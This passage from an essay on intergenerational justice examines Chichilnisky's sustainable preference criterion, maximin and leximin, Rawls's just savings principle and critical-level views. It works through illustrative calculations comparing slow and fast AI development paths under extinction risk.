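The table contains two kinds of failure. Only the first three criteria are dictatorships. Maximin responds to a catastrophe at any date if it creates a new worst-off generation, and overtaking responds to gains for both the present and the distant future. These two fail because Chichilnisky's definition also requires strong Pareto, completeness and a numerical representation. She defends the last two requirements on practical grounds: an incomplete ranking may leave a planner without an answer, and without a numerical function there are no prices for a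 cost-benefit analysis. A planner who can accept an incomplete ranking has no reason here to reject overtaking.

### The characterisation theorem

Chichilnisky's theorem adds two conditions. The ranking must be continuous in the sup norm, and the rate at which one generation's welfare can make up for another's must not depend on how well off they are. She calls the second condition independence. Every sustainable preference that satisfies both has the form

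W(x) = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + λ₃x₃ + … + φ(x)

The weights λ are all positive and have a finite sum. They may fall exponentially, as under discounted utilitarianism, but they need not. The term φ depends only on the long run, in the sense that changing finitely many generations never affects it.

The proof starts from independence, which makes W linear. A linear criterion assigns a weight to every set of generations. The weight is the value of a stream that gives one unit to each generation in the set and nothing to anyone else. Suppose that the set of all generations has a weight of 1, but the weights of the individual generations add up to only 0.6. The remaining 0.4 does not belong to any finite group of generations. A theorem of Kosaku Yosida and Edwin Hewitt shows that any such system of weights divides into these two parts. A sustainable preference needs both, because the criterion would be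 a dictatorship of the present without the remainder and a dictatorship of the future if the individual weights were all zero.

In Chichilnisky's theorem, "equal treatment" applies to the present and the future as two blocks, not to individual generations. Diamond's theorem already rules out equal treatment of generations for such rankings.

The independence condition also matters because it rules out giving a generation extra weight for being poor. Asheim reports in *Sustainable Intergenerational Preferences* that some recursive criteria, including sustainable discounted utilitarianism, avoid both dictatorships without taking Chichilnisky's form.

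### What the long-run term measures

When welfare converges over generations, the long-run term is a fixed weight multiplied by the limit. Under Slow, welfare is 20 from the third generation onwards. The first two generations do not affect φ, so Slow has the same long-run value as a constant stream at 20. By continuity, the same reasoning applies to streams that approach a limit without reaching it.

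The long-run level is harder to define for streams without a limit. For (20, 0, 20, 0, …), a level of 0, 10 or 20 would each be consistent with the theorem. Chichilnisky first defines the long-run term on streams with a limit, then appeals to the Hahn–Banach theorem, which guarantees that an extension to all bounded streams exists but doesn't select one. Chichilnisky (2009) acknowledges in *Avoiding Extinction* that the general proof of the Hahn–Banach theorem relies on the Axiom of Choice. This weakens her case against overtaking, because her criterion fills the gaps in the ranking with a choice that may be impossible to specify.

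An explicit alternative, which Chichilnisky uses in one of her proofs, is to add the lower limit to a discounted sum. This gives a complete ranking that avoids both dictatorships, but it violates independence because the lower limit is not linear. The streams (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …) each have a lower limit of 0, while their sum, (1, 1, 1, …), has a lower limit of 1. Chichilnisky nevertheless lists the lower limit as an example of the linear terms that her theorem describes.

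### Slow and Fast with a long-run term

Both paths in the worked example settle down, so the choice of extension does not affect them. Multiplying the discounted sum by 1 − β, as before, puts the two parts of the criterion on the same scale. If w is the share of the weight that goes to the long run, the value of a stream is

(1 − w) × (1 − β)(u₁ + βu₂ + β²u₃ + …) + w × long-run level

At 2% a year, the two paths have these values:

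| | Discounted part | Long-run part |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 13.5 | 20 |
| Fast | 15.3 | 18 |

Fast scores 1.79 higher than Slow in the discounted part and 2 lower in the long-run part. The two differences cancel when w, the weight on the long-run term, is 1.79/(1.79 + 2), or about 47%. Slow ranks higher when w is above that threshold. The threshold is 22% at a pure rate of 1% and 54% at 3%. If w is above 56%, Slow ranks higher at every discount factor.

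The same formula gives the highest extinction risk that a planner with a pure rate of 2% would accept for the sake of Fast.

| Weight on the long run | Highest acceptable extinction risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26.3% |
| 10% | 21.8% |
| 25% | 16.3% |
| 50% | 9.3% |
| 75% | 4.1% |
| 90% | 1.5% |

Under Chichilnisky's criterion, unlike under overtaking, the planner accepts some risk whenever the long run gets less than 100% of the weight, because gains to the first generations can still compensate for a small long-run loss. Putting 90% of the weight on the long run affects this choice about as much as cutting the pure rate of time preference from 2% to 0.1%.

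These percentages depend on how the planner scales the discounted sum, so a long-run weight means little unless the scaling is known. Without the factor 1 − β, a constant stream at 20 would be worth 44 in the discounted part and 20 in the long-run part, and Slow would need a long-run weight of 66% instead of 47%.

### When the danger never ends

Chichilnisky's theorem covers streams without risk, and the calculations above extend it by using expected welfare. With this extension, the long-run term can drop out of the comparison if some danger of extinction persists forever. Suppose every generation on either path has a 0.1% chance of being the last, on top of the single 10% risk under Fast. From the third generation onwards, generation t under Slow then has an expected welfare of 20 × 0.999^(t−1), which falls slowly towards zero. Expected welfare under Fast also tends to zero, so the long-run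 term is zero for both paths.

Only a discounted sum remains, with a discount factor of 0.5483 instead of 0.5488. Fast ranks higher at 2% a year even with 99% of the weight on the long run. If both paths have a constant hazard, the criterion reduces to discounted utilitarianism, and the ranking again depends on the pure rate.

The collapse seems out of proportion to a hazard of 0.1% per generation. Humanity would last about 1,000 generations on average, or 30,000 years, yet the criterion would treat it as having no long run. Chichilnisky accepts that life on earth is certain to end, and she answers the general worry about infinite horizons with a turnpike theorem. In her model, a planner manages a renewable resource, such as a forest, and gives equal weight to a finite number of generations. As that number grows, the planner's best path spends more and more time near the green golden rule,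 the highest level of welfare that society can sustain forever. When a best path exists under sustainable preferences, it approaches the same level. The infinite-horizon model can therefore guide planning over a long but finite future.

But the theorem assumes a known final date, and a hazard makes that date uncertain. A planner could instead measure the long run at some distant generation. At a 0.1% hazard, the chance of reaching the hundredth generation is about 91%, so a term for that generation would still favour Slow. The chance of reaching the five-thousandth is below 1%, so the choice of generation matters greatly. Any fixed choice also reintroduces the dictatorship of the present, because people after that generation count only through the discounted sum.

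The long-run term has more influence when one path eventually ends the danger and the other never does. If a path leaves a positive chance of surviving forever, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model allows, its long-run term is that chance multiplied by the level survivors reach. If the hazard is permanent, the term is zero. Suppose Slow ends all danger, while Fast leaves a hazard of 0.1% per generation after its initial 10% risk. The long-run term is then 20 for Slow and 0 for Fast. With discounting at 2% a year, Slow ranks higher if the long run gets more than about 8% of the weight, down from 47%.

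In the reverse case, Fast ends the danger for those who survive its initial risk, while every generation under Slow has a 0.1% chance of being the last. At a pure discount rate of 0.1% a year, the discounted part still favours Slow, by 18.8 to 17.8. The long-run part favours Fast, by 18 to 0, so a long-run weight of just over 5% is enough to reverse the ranking. Concern for the long run favours whichever path can end the hazard, which need not be the cautious one.

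Chichilnisky's own example of extinction has the same structure. An economy depends on trees, which will die out unless people make a minimum investment in each of the first N periods. If they don't, then K periods later welfare falls to zero and stays there. For every discount factor, there are values of N and K for which discounting makes it optimal to let the forest disappear. With a large enough weight on the long run, it is optimal to preserve the forest.

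### Plans that are always better later

As with overtaking in Gale's cake example, there may be no best plan under this criterion. Suppose that everybody lives at 20, but one generation can live at 10 to make an investment that raises all later generations to 25. At 2% a year, the discounted gains are worth less than the sacrifice, so the investment lowers the discounted part. It raises the long-run part from 20 to 25, whenever it happens. With half the weight on each part, the possible plans have these values:

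| Generation that invests | Value of the plan |
|---|---|
| First | 21.62 |
| Second | 22.01 |
| Third | 22.23 |
| Fifth | 22.42 |
| None | 20 |

Each delay pushes the net sacrifice further into the future, where it counts for less, without making the long run any worse. The value approaches 22.5 but never reaches it, and a planner who delays forever gets the worst result in the table.

Asheim and Ekeland (2015), in *Resource Conservation across Generations in a Ramsey-Chichilnisky Model*, find the same problem in a standard growth model, where each generation divides output between consuming and adding to a stock of capital or natural resources. The model has no best path because postponing the response to the long-run term always raises the discounted part.

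Letting the pure rate fall over time can restore a best plan. In Chichilnisky's renewable-resource model, a best path exists if and only if the rate approaches zero. In the investment example, once the rate has fallen below about 1.35% a year, investing raises the discounted part too, so there is no further reason to wait. Chichilnisky adds that falling rates match experimental evidence, which she calls tentative. People in these studies discounted at 15% or more over periods of up to five years, but at only about 2% over a century.

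In *Avoiding Extinction*, Chichilnisky replied differently. Physical systems can change only so fast, and she argued that a best plan always exists if a common bound limits how much the possible paths vary. The investment example contradicts this. Welfare in each plan falls at most once, by 10, and rises once, by 15, so all the plans satisfy such a bound, yet none is best. As investment is delayed further, the plans converge generation by generation to the plan that never invests, but the long-run term stays at 25 for every plan that invests and is only 20 for the one that never does.

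Extinction risk can solve the problem if delaying the investment lowers the chance of reaching the long run. Suppose that the investment also removes a danger, and that each generation that passes without it has a 1% chance of being the last. With the same weights as before, the best plan is then for the third generation to invest.

### Why later generations may not follow the plan

If the third generation comes into existence and applies the same criterion from its own date, it faces the same choice as the first. It would rather leave the investment to the fifth generation, which would rather leave it to the seventh. As a result, no generation makes the investment, even though a best plan exists at every date.

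Asheim and Ekeland explain that the inconsistency arises because a given date gains weight in the discounted part as it approaches, while the weight on the infinite future stays the same. They also cite Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv, who showed that a society whose members discount at different rates will be time-inconsistent unless it ignores some members' preferences or violates the Pareto principle. Chichilnisky's criterion in effect combines the preferences of an impatient person with those of someone who does not discount at all. The falling pure rate that restored a best plan also leads to time inconsistency if each generation starts again with a high rate.

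Ekeland, Long and Zhou (2015), in *A new class of problems in the calculus of variations*, therefore look for an equilibrium instead of a best plan. An equilibrium is a strategy that each generation wants to follow if it expects all later ones to do so. In the example, suppose everybody expects every seventh generation to invest if no one has done so yet. If a generation refused on its turn, the next turn would come seven generations later, and the danger accumulated by then makes refusing worse than investing. Generations between turns prefer to wait. The strategy is consistent whichever of the first seven generations has the first turn, so the example has more than one equilibrium. In their growth model, Ekeland and colleagues likewise find a continuum of equilibria, which lead to different long-run levels of capital.

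Asheim and Ekeland reduce this multiplicity by assuming that each generation coordinates on an almost best equilibrium and expects its successors to do the same. Whether the long-run term then restrains the present depends on how productive the initial stock is. If the stock is so productive that even a discounting planner would build it up, the term changes nothing. If its productivity is low enough that a discounting planner would run it down, the term can lead generations to conserve more. Asheim and Ekeland consider this attractive because the present helps a poorer future without having an unlimited duty to save for a richer one.

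### Fixing the weight

The axioms require only that the long-run weight be positive, and a planner with a pure rate of 2% could choose Slow or Fast depending on how large that weight is. Colleagues objected that nobody knew its value, and in *Avoiding Extinction* Chichilnisky proposed deriving it from a survival constraint. A planner maximises an ordinary discounted sum but must keep long-run welfare at or above some minimum. According to her theorem, this leads to the same choices as a sustainable preference whose long-run weight equals the marginal utility of the threatened resource at the point of extinction.

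Suppose the horizon is finite and a planner must guarantee the final generation a minimum level of welfare. Each additional unit of final welfare requires giving up more discounted welfare than the last, and at the minimum, another unit would require giving up three discounted units. If the planner drops the requirement and instead gives final welfare a weight of three, the planner chooses the same level, because that weight matches the tradeoff at the minimum.

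This argument is less secure when extended to an endless future. Chichilnisky's proof treats infinite time as equivalent to a finite list of periods, but the mathematical object she uses to represent it has infinitely many points. The investment example causes trouble here too, because a planner who must reach a long-run level of 25 but otherwise discounts will postpone the investment forever. The constrained problem therefore has no best plan either.

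The proposal also does not always determine a weight. Requiring expected long-run welfare to be at least 19 excludes Fast and leaves Slow, and every weight above 47% does the same. When the options vary continuously, the constraint can determine a single weight, but the planner must still decide how much long-run welfare to require.

### The climate study

In *Climate policy without intertemporal dictatorship* (2017), Botzen, van den Bergh and Chichilnisky tested the criterion in the 2008 version of DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate. A computer cannot evaluate welfare at infinity, so they replaced the long-run term with undiscounted utility in 2200. They compared the results with those from standard discounting at 1.5% a year, an undiscounted sum and the green golden rule, which here counts only utility in 2200.

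The calculation covered sixty periods, and giving the final term one sixtieth of the weight produced the same policy as standard discounting. The policy changed only when the weight on the discounted part became extremely small.

| Criterion | Emissions cut in 2015 | Emissions cut in 2105 | Warming in 2195 | Output in 2195, trillion dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard discounting | 16% | 44% | 3.47°C | 781 |
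| Undiscounted sum | 25% | 67% | 2.36°C | 815 |
| One billionth on the discounted part | 18% | 46% | 3.27°C | 799 |
| One ten-billionth | 5% | 100% | 2.31°C | 318 |
| One hundred-billionth | 100% | 100% | 0.94°C | 322 |
| Green golden rule | 100% | 100% | 0.94°C | 322 |

The weight matters only within a range so narrow that no one could choose a value from it on ethical grounds. Botzen and colleagues reply that a weight is small only relative to the model's other terms, and that marginal utility near extinction would justify putting nearly all the weight on the final term. They concede that this argument does not give a specific weight.

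The scaling of the discounted sum also explains a surprising result. When Botzen and colleagues lowered the pure rate to 0.1%, with one hundred-billionth of the weight on the discounted part, warming in 2105 rose from 1.04°C to 2.00°C. The lower rate made the discounted sum larger, which reduced the relative influence of the final term. Multiplying the sum by 1 − β would have removed this change of scale.

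The figures for the most extreme weights are also questionable. The green golden rule should make people in 2200 as well off as possible, but output in 2195 is much lower under it than under the undiscounted sum. Under the study's standard damage formula, warming of 2.36°C reduces output by only about 1.5%, far too little to make up the difference. Botzen and colleagues report that their software found a global optimum in every run, but the undiscounted policy appears to serve the final generation better than the policy that counts only that generation. The figures are therefore weak evidence about the weight at which the long-run term begins to matter.

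The run with one ten-billionth of the weight on the discounted part shows a different weakness, if its general pattern is sound. It cuts emissions less in 2015 than standard discounting does, but completely by 2105. The discounted part benefits early generations and the final term benefits the last one, but neither gives much protection to the generations in between. Botzen and colleagues suggest that a planner who wants a smoother path may prefer the undiscounted sum, which also avoids the choice of a discount rate and a long-run weight.

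The problem comes from the axioms. Asheim points out that they protect the present and the infinite future, but not generations at a finite distance. A criterion can satisfy both axioms and still give almost no weight to any particular later generation, such as the tenth.

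## Maximin between generations

Maximin ranks streams by the welfare of their worst-off generation. It therefore ranks (10, 12, 20, 20, …) above (9, 50, 50, 50, …), and no gain to the generations at 50 can reverse this. If the tenth generation is the poorest, maximin ranks the stream by that generation's welfare alone, whereas Chichilnisky's criterion can give it almost no weight.

Maximin also ignores gains to better-off generations that take nothing from the worst off. It treats (10, 10, 10, …) and (10, 12, 20, 20, …) as equally good, although every generation after the first is better off in the second stream. Leximin, short for lexicographic maximin, breaks such ties by comparing the next worst-off group and, as the philosopher Jane English explains in *Justice between generations*, continues through all levels if ties remain. It therefore ranks (10, 12, 20, 20, …) higher.

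When streams are endless, comparing their generations from the worst off upward may produce ties forever. The usual solution, which resembles overtaking, is to sort the first T generations of each stream from worst off to best off and compare the two lists. One stream ranks higher if its list comes out ahead for every sufficiently large T. Like overtaking, this method leaves some pairs of streams unranked.

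### The argument from the original position

John Rawls made the best-known case for maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued from the original position, where people choose principles without knowing their own place in society. Vickrey and Harsanyi assumed that the choosers had an equal chance of occupying each place, which leads to utilitarianism, but Rawls thought they had no basis for any probabilities. According to *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth* (Picchio 2024), he thought maximin was rational when, in addition, the choosers can gain little above the level it guarantees and the alternatives might leave them with a life they could hardly accept.

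Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, answered that Vickrey and Harsanyi's utilities already include aversion to risk, and that maximin is the limiting case in which this aversion has no bound. He replaced each utility level *U* with −*U*^(−*a*), where a higher *a* means more aversion to risk. For example, an even chance of 10 or 20 is better than an even chance of 12 or 13 when *a* is 2, but worse when *a* is 3. As *a* grows without limit, only the lower number in each pair matters.

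Arrow imagined medical procedures that keep some people barely alive, with little satisfaction, but are so expensive that they reduce everyone else to poverty. Maximin is so cautious that it would apparently require them. Rawls thought that such conflicts would not arise in practice, because better prospects for the advantaged pay for training and encourage work that also benefits the worst off. Even if this reply works among contemporaries, it doesn't carry over to generations, because a rich later generation can't send anything back to a poor earlier one.

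### A poor first generation

Arrow pointed out that maximin sets saving at zero if each generation cares only about its own consumption, because any saving would leave the first generation worse off than all later ones. If technology improves anyway, later generations will be richer even without saving, and maximin requires the present generation to run down the capital it has inherited. Population growth is an exception, because a growing population needs more capital to keep consumption per person constant. The required saving rate is the population growth rate multiplied by the ratio of capital to yearly output. With growth of 1% and capital worth three years' output, it is 3%.

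Long (2007), in *A Mixed Bentham-Rawls Criterion for Intergenerational Equity*, illustrates the drawback of maximin with a society that lives off a renewable resource, such as a fishery, with an initial stock of 0.2. The stock left after each generation's harvest grows to its square root by the next generation, so 0.04 becomes 0.2 again. The society can therefore harvest 0.16 forever, and maximin selects this path. A discounted utilitarian with log utility and a discount factor of 0.8 lets the stock grow.

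| Generation | Harvest under maximin | Harvest under discounted utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.170 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.202 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.220 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 0.235 |
| Long run | 0.16 | 0.24 |

Only the first generation does worse under discounting, and in the long run its descendants harvest 50% more than they would under maximin.

A much smaller sacrifice would also help later generations. In an illustrative calculation for the same fishery, if the first generation harvested 0.15 instead of 0.16, every later generation could harvest 0.174. Maximin rejects even this plan because its worst-off generation gets only 0.15. Leximin rejects it too, because better-off generations affect its ranking only when the worst off are tied. This is why Asheim objects that leximin may perpetuate poverty.

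### Rawls's just savings principle

Rawls declined to apply maximin between generations. His version for contemporaries, the difference principle, requires inequalities to work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Applied to saving, it would leave a poor society without the material base that he believed just institutions need. He also thought of justice as fair terms of cooperation that benefit each side, but he wrote that "We can do something for posterity but it can do nothing for us."

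Rawls also thought that undiscounted utilitarianism could demand too much saving. Mogensen's seminar talk *The good news about just saving* cites a model of Arrow's in which the theory requires the present generation to save at least two thirds of its output.

Rawls proposed a just savings principle with two stages. A society first accumulates capital, at a low rate while people are poor and at a higher rate as saving becomes easier, though he gave no actual rates. Once it has firmly established just institutions, it only has to maintain them, and further growth is optional. The principle limits the difference principle, so a generation may not consume what its successors need for just institutions, even to help its own poorest members. Because the duty to save ends at a threshold, Picchio describes the view as sufficientarian, meaning that justice requires only that everyone have enough.

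Rawls still had to explain why people in the original position would choose to save. He thought that gathering everyone who will ever live would stretch the imagination too far, so he assumed that the choosers all belong to one generation but do not know which. Mogensen suggests that such a gathering would also be problematic because savings decisions affect who is born, so some of the choosers might never exist under the rule they choose. But if the choosers are contemporaries who care only about themselves, they will save nothing, because they can't change what their predecessors did.

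In 1971 Rawls answered that the choosers represent family lines and care about their descendants. Arrow found this a major departure from the self-interest Rawls had assumed everywhere else. If Rawls allows the choosers family feeling, it is unclear why he excludes national feeling or envy. If concern for the future rests only on family ties, people without children should presumably pay nothing towards schools or other public investment. English objected that Rawls had built the conclusion into his premises.

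Rawls later withdrew the family assumption and instead required the choosers to pick the principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed, an approach that English had developed independently. Suppose saving costs a generation 1 unit, and it has 5 units to divide if its predecessors saved and 2 if they did not. In either case it gains 1 unit by not saving, which was Rawls's original difficulty. But if all generations follow the same principle, each is left with 4 units if they save and 2 if they do not.

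Mogensen connects this reasoning to evidential decision theory, under which people should choose the option they would most like to learn they will choose. A decision to save can be evidence that earlier generations saved, even though it cannot cause them to save.

The first generation is still a problem, because it saves without having inherited anything. Picchio represents the choice with welfare levels of (2, 2, 2, 2) without saving and (1, 3, 5, 5) with it. Choosers who might be in the first generation would avoid saving if they reasoned by maximin. Picchio argues that they should instead choose the option with the best possible outcome, because the burden on early generations is tolerable and the potential gain is large. This justifies saving but undermines Rawls's threshold. By the same reasoning, a schedule that eventually reaches 6 is better than one that stops at 5, and Picchio accepts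 that the choosers would require continual growth.

### Parents who care about their children

Arrow, in another paper of 1973, and Partha Dasgupta in 1974 built Rawls's family lines into an economic model. Suga and Udagawa (2007), in *Axiomatic Re-examination of the Maximin Principle in Arrow-Dasgupta Economy*, restate it. Each generation inherits a stock of capital, consumes part of it, and leaves the rest to grow by a factor γ before the next generation inherits it. In the simplest version, a generation's welfare is

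U(own consumption) + β × U(children's consumption)

where β is the weight that parents give to their children. Maximin then applies to this combined welfare. If γβ is greater than 1, parents would rather leave an additional unit to their children than consume it when both consume the same amount, so one might expect steady growth. But the maximin path goes up and down forever.

Suppose the initial stock is 100, γ = 2, β = 0.8 and U is logarithmic. Consuming 50 in every generation would keep the stock constant. Under maximin, the first generation consumes only 41.7, so its children inherit 116.7. The children consume 66.7, which brings the stock back to 100, and the cycle repeats. Both generations have higher welfare than under constant consumption, but the first is still worse off than the second. If the second generation passed on more than 100, it would have to consume less, and the first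 would lose part of the increase in its children's consumption that it had saved for. According to Long, Dasgupta concluded that a poor economy "is not allowed to lift itself permanently out of poverty".

The plan also fails if the second generation applies maximin from its own date. It would then treat itself as the start of a cycle and consume 48.6 instead of 66.7. The first generation would end up with less welfare than under constant consumption, because its children would not consume what it saved for them. Dasgupta found saving rates that each generation would be willing to follow, given what its successors would do, but other plans would have made some generations better off and none worse off.

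Later economists assumed that parents care about their children's overall welfare, which includes the children's concern for the grandchildren, and so on. Long reports that Guillermo Calvo and Alvaro Rodriguez found the maximin plan time-consistent in a simple growth model, although Asheim showed that the inconsistency returns when the economy depends on an exhaustible resource.

This form of altruism can justify growth, but it does so by reintroducing discounting. In the fishery example, suppose each generation gives its children's welfare a weight of 0.8. The first generation's welfare is then the discounted sum of utilities over the whole future. Along the path that maximises this sum, consumption rises, so every later generation has higher welfare than the first. No other path can give the first generation higher welfare, so this is also the maximin path. Maximin and discounted utilitarianism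 therefore agree here, and how much the present saves depends on how strongly parents care about their descendants.

Self-interest can also support some saving. HET Website's *Intertemporal Justice* cites a model by Edmund Phelps and John Riley in which generations overlap, so people who save when young can recover part of the cost when they are old. Another option is to guarantee a minimum and allow growth above it, which Long does by combining maximin with discounting. In the fishery example, the first two generations harvest 0.15 each, and the harvest then rises towards 0.24.

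### Constant consumption from a finite resource

Maximin is more attractive when later generations are in danger of being poorer. In 1974 the economist Robert Solow applied it to an economy that cannot produce anything without an exhaustible resource, such as oil. With a constant population and no technological progress, the maximin planner looks for the highest level of consumption that can last forever. That level can be positive if machines and buildings can replace enough of the resource as it runs down.

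Hartwick (1976), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Investing of Rents from Exhaustible Resources*, found the saving rule that keeps consumption constant. Each year society invests an amount equal to the rents from the resource, which here means the quantity used, R, multiplied by its price, p. Let I be investment and r the return on capital. Output then changes by rI because there is more capital, and by pΔR because resource use changes. Investment changes by pΔR + RΔp. On an efficient path the price rises at the rate r, since otherwise society could gain by extracting the resource sooner or later, so RΔp = rpR. Consumption is output minus investment, so

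change in consumption = (rI + pΔR) − (pΔR + rpR) = r(I − pR)

When investment equals the rents, this is zero.

Suppose that, in the standard Cobb–Douglas model, capital earns 30% of income and the resource 10%, initial capital is worth three years' output, and society invests 10% of its output every year. Capital doubles within 30 years, and the economy can then produce the same output with one eighth of the original resource flow. The total resource needed over an endless future is finite because capital's share of income is larger than the resource's. If capital's share were equal or smaller, no positive level of consumption could last forever.

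A discounting planner would depart from this path. In the example, the return on capital starts at 10%, falls to 2% after 120 years and keeps falling towards zero. By the formula r = ρ + γg, consumption should decline once the return r is below the pure rate of time preference ρ. A planner with a pure rate of 2% would therefore let each generation after year 120 be poorer than the one before, while maximin keeps them all as well off as the first.

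### Slow and Fast without extinction

If we set aside the extinction branch for now, Fast always gives (12, 20, 20, …) and Slow gives (10, 12, 20, 20, …). The present generation is the worst off on both paths, with 12 under Fast and 10 under Slow, so maximin ranks Fast higher. Any criterion that satisfies strong Pareto gives the same ranking, since no generation does worse under Fast and the first two do better, so this case does little to distinguish maximin from those criteria.

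The criteria evaluate variants of Fast differently. In the table, "one poor generation" means that a disaster caused by AI development leaves the fortieth generation with a welfare level of 9, after which welfare recovers. The results are again illustrative calculations.

| Outcome of Fast | Maximin | Discounting at 2% a year | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, then 20 forever | Fast | Fast | Fast |
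| 12 forever | Fast | Slow | Slow |
| 12, then 20, with one poor generation | Slow | Fast | Slow |
| 12, then 25, with one poor generation | Slow | Fast | Fast |

In the second row, AI development benefits people now alive but then stalls, so every generation from the third onwards has 8 units less than under Slow. Maximin still favours Fast, because the present generation gains 2 units and nobody falls below 12. A discounted utilitarian would accept this trade only with a pure rate above about 3.1% a year. When later generations would be richer anyway, maximin can favour the present more strongly than heavy discounting does, despite its reputation for protecting the future. Many forecasts of advanced AI include large increases in wealth, and a maximin planner who accepted them would have little reason to ask people now alive to wait.

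The one poor generation reverses maximin's ranking, because its 9 units are fewer than the 10 the present generation has under Slow. The date of the loss makes no difference to maximin, whereas at a pure rate of 2% a year, the fortieth generation's loss of 11 units counts for less than a billionth of a unit today. Under maximin, gains to others cannot offset this loss either. In the last row, every generation from the third onwards except the fortieth gains 5 units compared with Slow, and overtaking favours Fast, but maximin still favours Slow.

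Maximin protects later generations only if Fast would leave them worse off than the present generation would be under Slow. If the disaster left the fortieth generation at 11 instead of 9, maximin would favour Fast again, although that generation would have had 20 under Slow. The poorer the present generation would be under Slow, the further Fast can reduce the welfare of later generations before maximin rules it out. If the disaster is only possible, we must also decide whether to apply maximin to expected welfare or to each outcome separately. Extinction leaves no generation at 9, so it lowers the minimum only if people who never exist have a welfare level.

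## Whether generations that never exist count as the worst off

In the extinction branch of Fast, the present generation lives at 12 and nobody comes after it. To rank this outcome by maximin, we have to decide whether the missing generations count. If they count as living at 0, the minimum is 0, lower than any level under Slow. If only people who live count, the minimum is 12, higher than the 10 that the present generation gets under Slow. Maximin would then rank Slow below certain extinction after one generation.

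### The argument for counting missing generations

A defender of maximin can try to avoid this conclusion with the following argument:

1. Maximin compares positions in history, such as that of the second generation, whoever fills them.
2. A generation that extinction prevents from existing still has a position.
3. The welfare level of that position is below that of every generation that lives.
4. Extinction therefore produces the lowest possible minimum, so maximin ranks it last.

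The first premise helps with the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in 1984. Large policies change who has children and when, so they eventually change which people exist. *Treating future people impartially implies avoiding future lives with low well-being* (Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber, 2020) makes this point about climate policy, and it presumably holds for AI development too. Suppose the fortieth generation has 9 under Fast and would have had 20 under Slow. The people living at 9 would never have existed under Slow, so Fast has not made them worse off. If a planner could object only to harms to particular people, their poverty would not count against Fast. Comparing positions avoids this problem, because the fortieth generation has 9 under Fast and 20 under Slow, whoever its members are.

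But Rawls gave priority to the worst off because a society should be able to justify its inequalities to them. Someone living at 9 can demand a justification even if they owe their existence to the policy. If a generation never exists, nobody can demand one. Comparing positions makes sense when different people would fill the same position, but the argument extends the comparison to a position that nobody fills.

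One argument for the second premise is that governments already plan for positions without knowing who will fill them, for example when they decide how to store nuclear waste. If Slow would bring a second generation into existence at 12, it seems arbitrary to ignore that generation just because the planner chose the path on which it never appears. However, if extinction leaves positions empty, any fall in the birth rate does too. A couple who decided against another child would leave a position at the lowest possible level, and maximin would have to treat this as seriously as extinction. The defender can reply that positions belong to whole generations, not to individuals, but it is then hard to explain why a single person is enough to fill a generation's position completely when having no one leaves it at the lowest level.

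Rawls's original position does not settle this question. His choosers know that they exist, so none of them can turn out to belong to a generation that never exists. If they care only about how badly off they might be, they have no reason to prevent an extinction that comes after their own time. If the choosers are instead possible people, each of whom might never exist, then only a tiny fraction of them will ever exist under any principle. The worst prospect is then the same whichever principle they choose, so maximin gives them no reason to prefer one to another.

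Supporters of the third premise can say that most people are glad to be alive, and that someone who lives at 12 has something that a person who never lives lacks. The usual reply is that an event can be worse for a person only if that person exists at some time. Death deprives someone of the years they would have had, but if nobody is ever conceived, nobody suffers a loss. Some philosophers answer that existence can be good for the person who exists even though non-existence would not have been bad for anyone. This would explain why people are glad to be alive, but it does not give people who never exist a welfare level, which maximin needs.

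Even if people who never exist had a level of wellbeing, it might not be the lowest. Some lives may contain so much suffering that it would be better not to live them. Such lives fall below 0 on a scale where 0 marks a life only just worth living. Ranking non-existence below them would imply that a generation in permanent agony is better than no generation at all.

People who reject the argument can still think extinction terrible for other reasons. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen describes philosophers who hold that existing things of value, including humanity, deserve to be conserved. On this view, the loss does not depend on the welfare of anyone who fails to exist. Mogensen also notes that Parfit, in the last book he published in his lifetime, asked whether the good in human history would outweigh the suffering. Parfit leaned towards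 yes, but his discussion was short and inconclusive.

### Testing both answers

If humanity must end some day, counting missing generations at 0 makes maximin rank all histories in which nobody lives below 0 as equally good. Endlessly many missing generations follow each of these histories, so each has a minimum of 0. Maximin therefore treats a thousand prosperous generations and two miserable ones as equally good. Slow and Fast would also tie, however large the immediate risk under Fast.

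Leximin breaks these ties, but in favour of the longer history. It ranks 1,001 generations at welfare 1 above 1,000 generations at welfare 100, because the shorter history has one more position at 0. An additional generation with positive welfare, however small, outweighs any improvement in the lives of the others.

A planner could instead count only the missing generations that at least one available option would bring into existence. No option lets humanity live forever, so this removes the infinite sequence of zeros. But the ranking of two histories then depends on which other options are available. If the only options are (10) and (9, 9), then (10) lacks a second generation, so its minimum is 0 and (9, 9) ranks higher. If (8, 8, 8) is also available, both (10) and (9, 9) lack a third generation, so they tie at 0.

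Leaving missing generations out has a more disturbing consequence, which is that extinction can count as an improvement. The history (10, 12, 5) has a minimum of 5, while (10, 12) has a minimum of 10, so ending history before the third generation counts as better, even if people in that generation would consider their lives well worth living. Adding a generation can lower the minimum but never raise it, so survival never counts as better than extinction. A planner who expected even one distant generation to be worse off than everyone before it would prefer humanity to end before that generation.

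One reply is that Rawls proposed his principles for laws and institutions, so it is a mistake to apply them to whether humanity should continue. If so, his principles do not lead to this conclusion, but maximin also cannot rank a path that risks extinction against one that does not.

### Critical levels

Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson developed an approach between these two answers, based on a critical level of lifetime welfare at which an additional life makes an outcome neither better nor worse. According to Asheim and colleagues, it was meant partly to avoid what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a very large population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

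The utilitarian version subtracts the critical level from each person's welfare before summing, which is equivalent to treating missing people as if they lived at the critical level. In an illustrative calculation with a critical level of 8, each later generation under Fast has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 8, or 18.8, instead of 18. Extinction is then a smaller loss, and discounted utilitarianism ranks Slow higher only when the pure rate of time preference is below about 0.41% a year, compared with 0.71% when missing generations count as 0.

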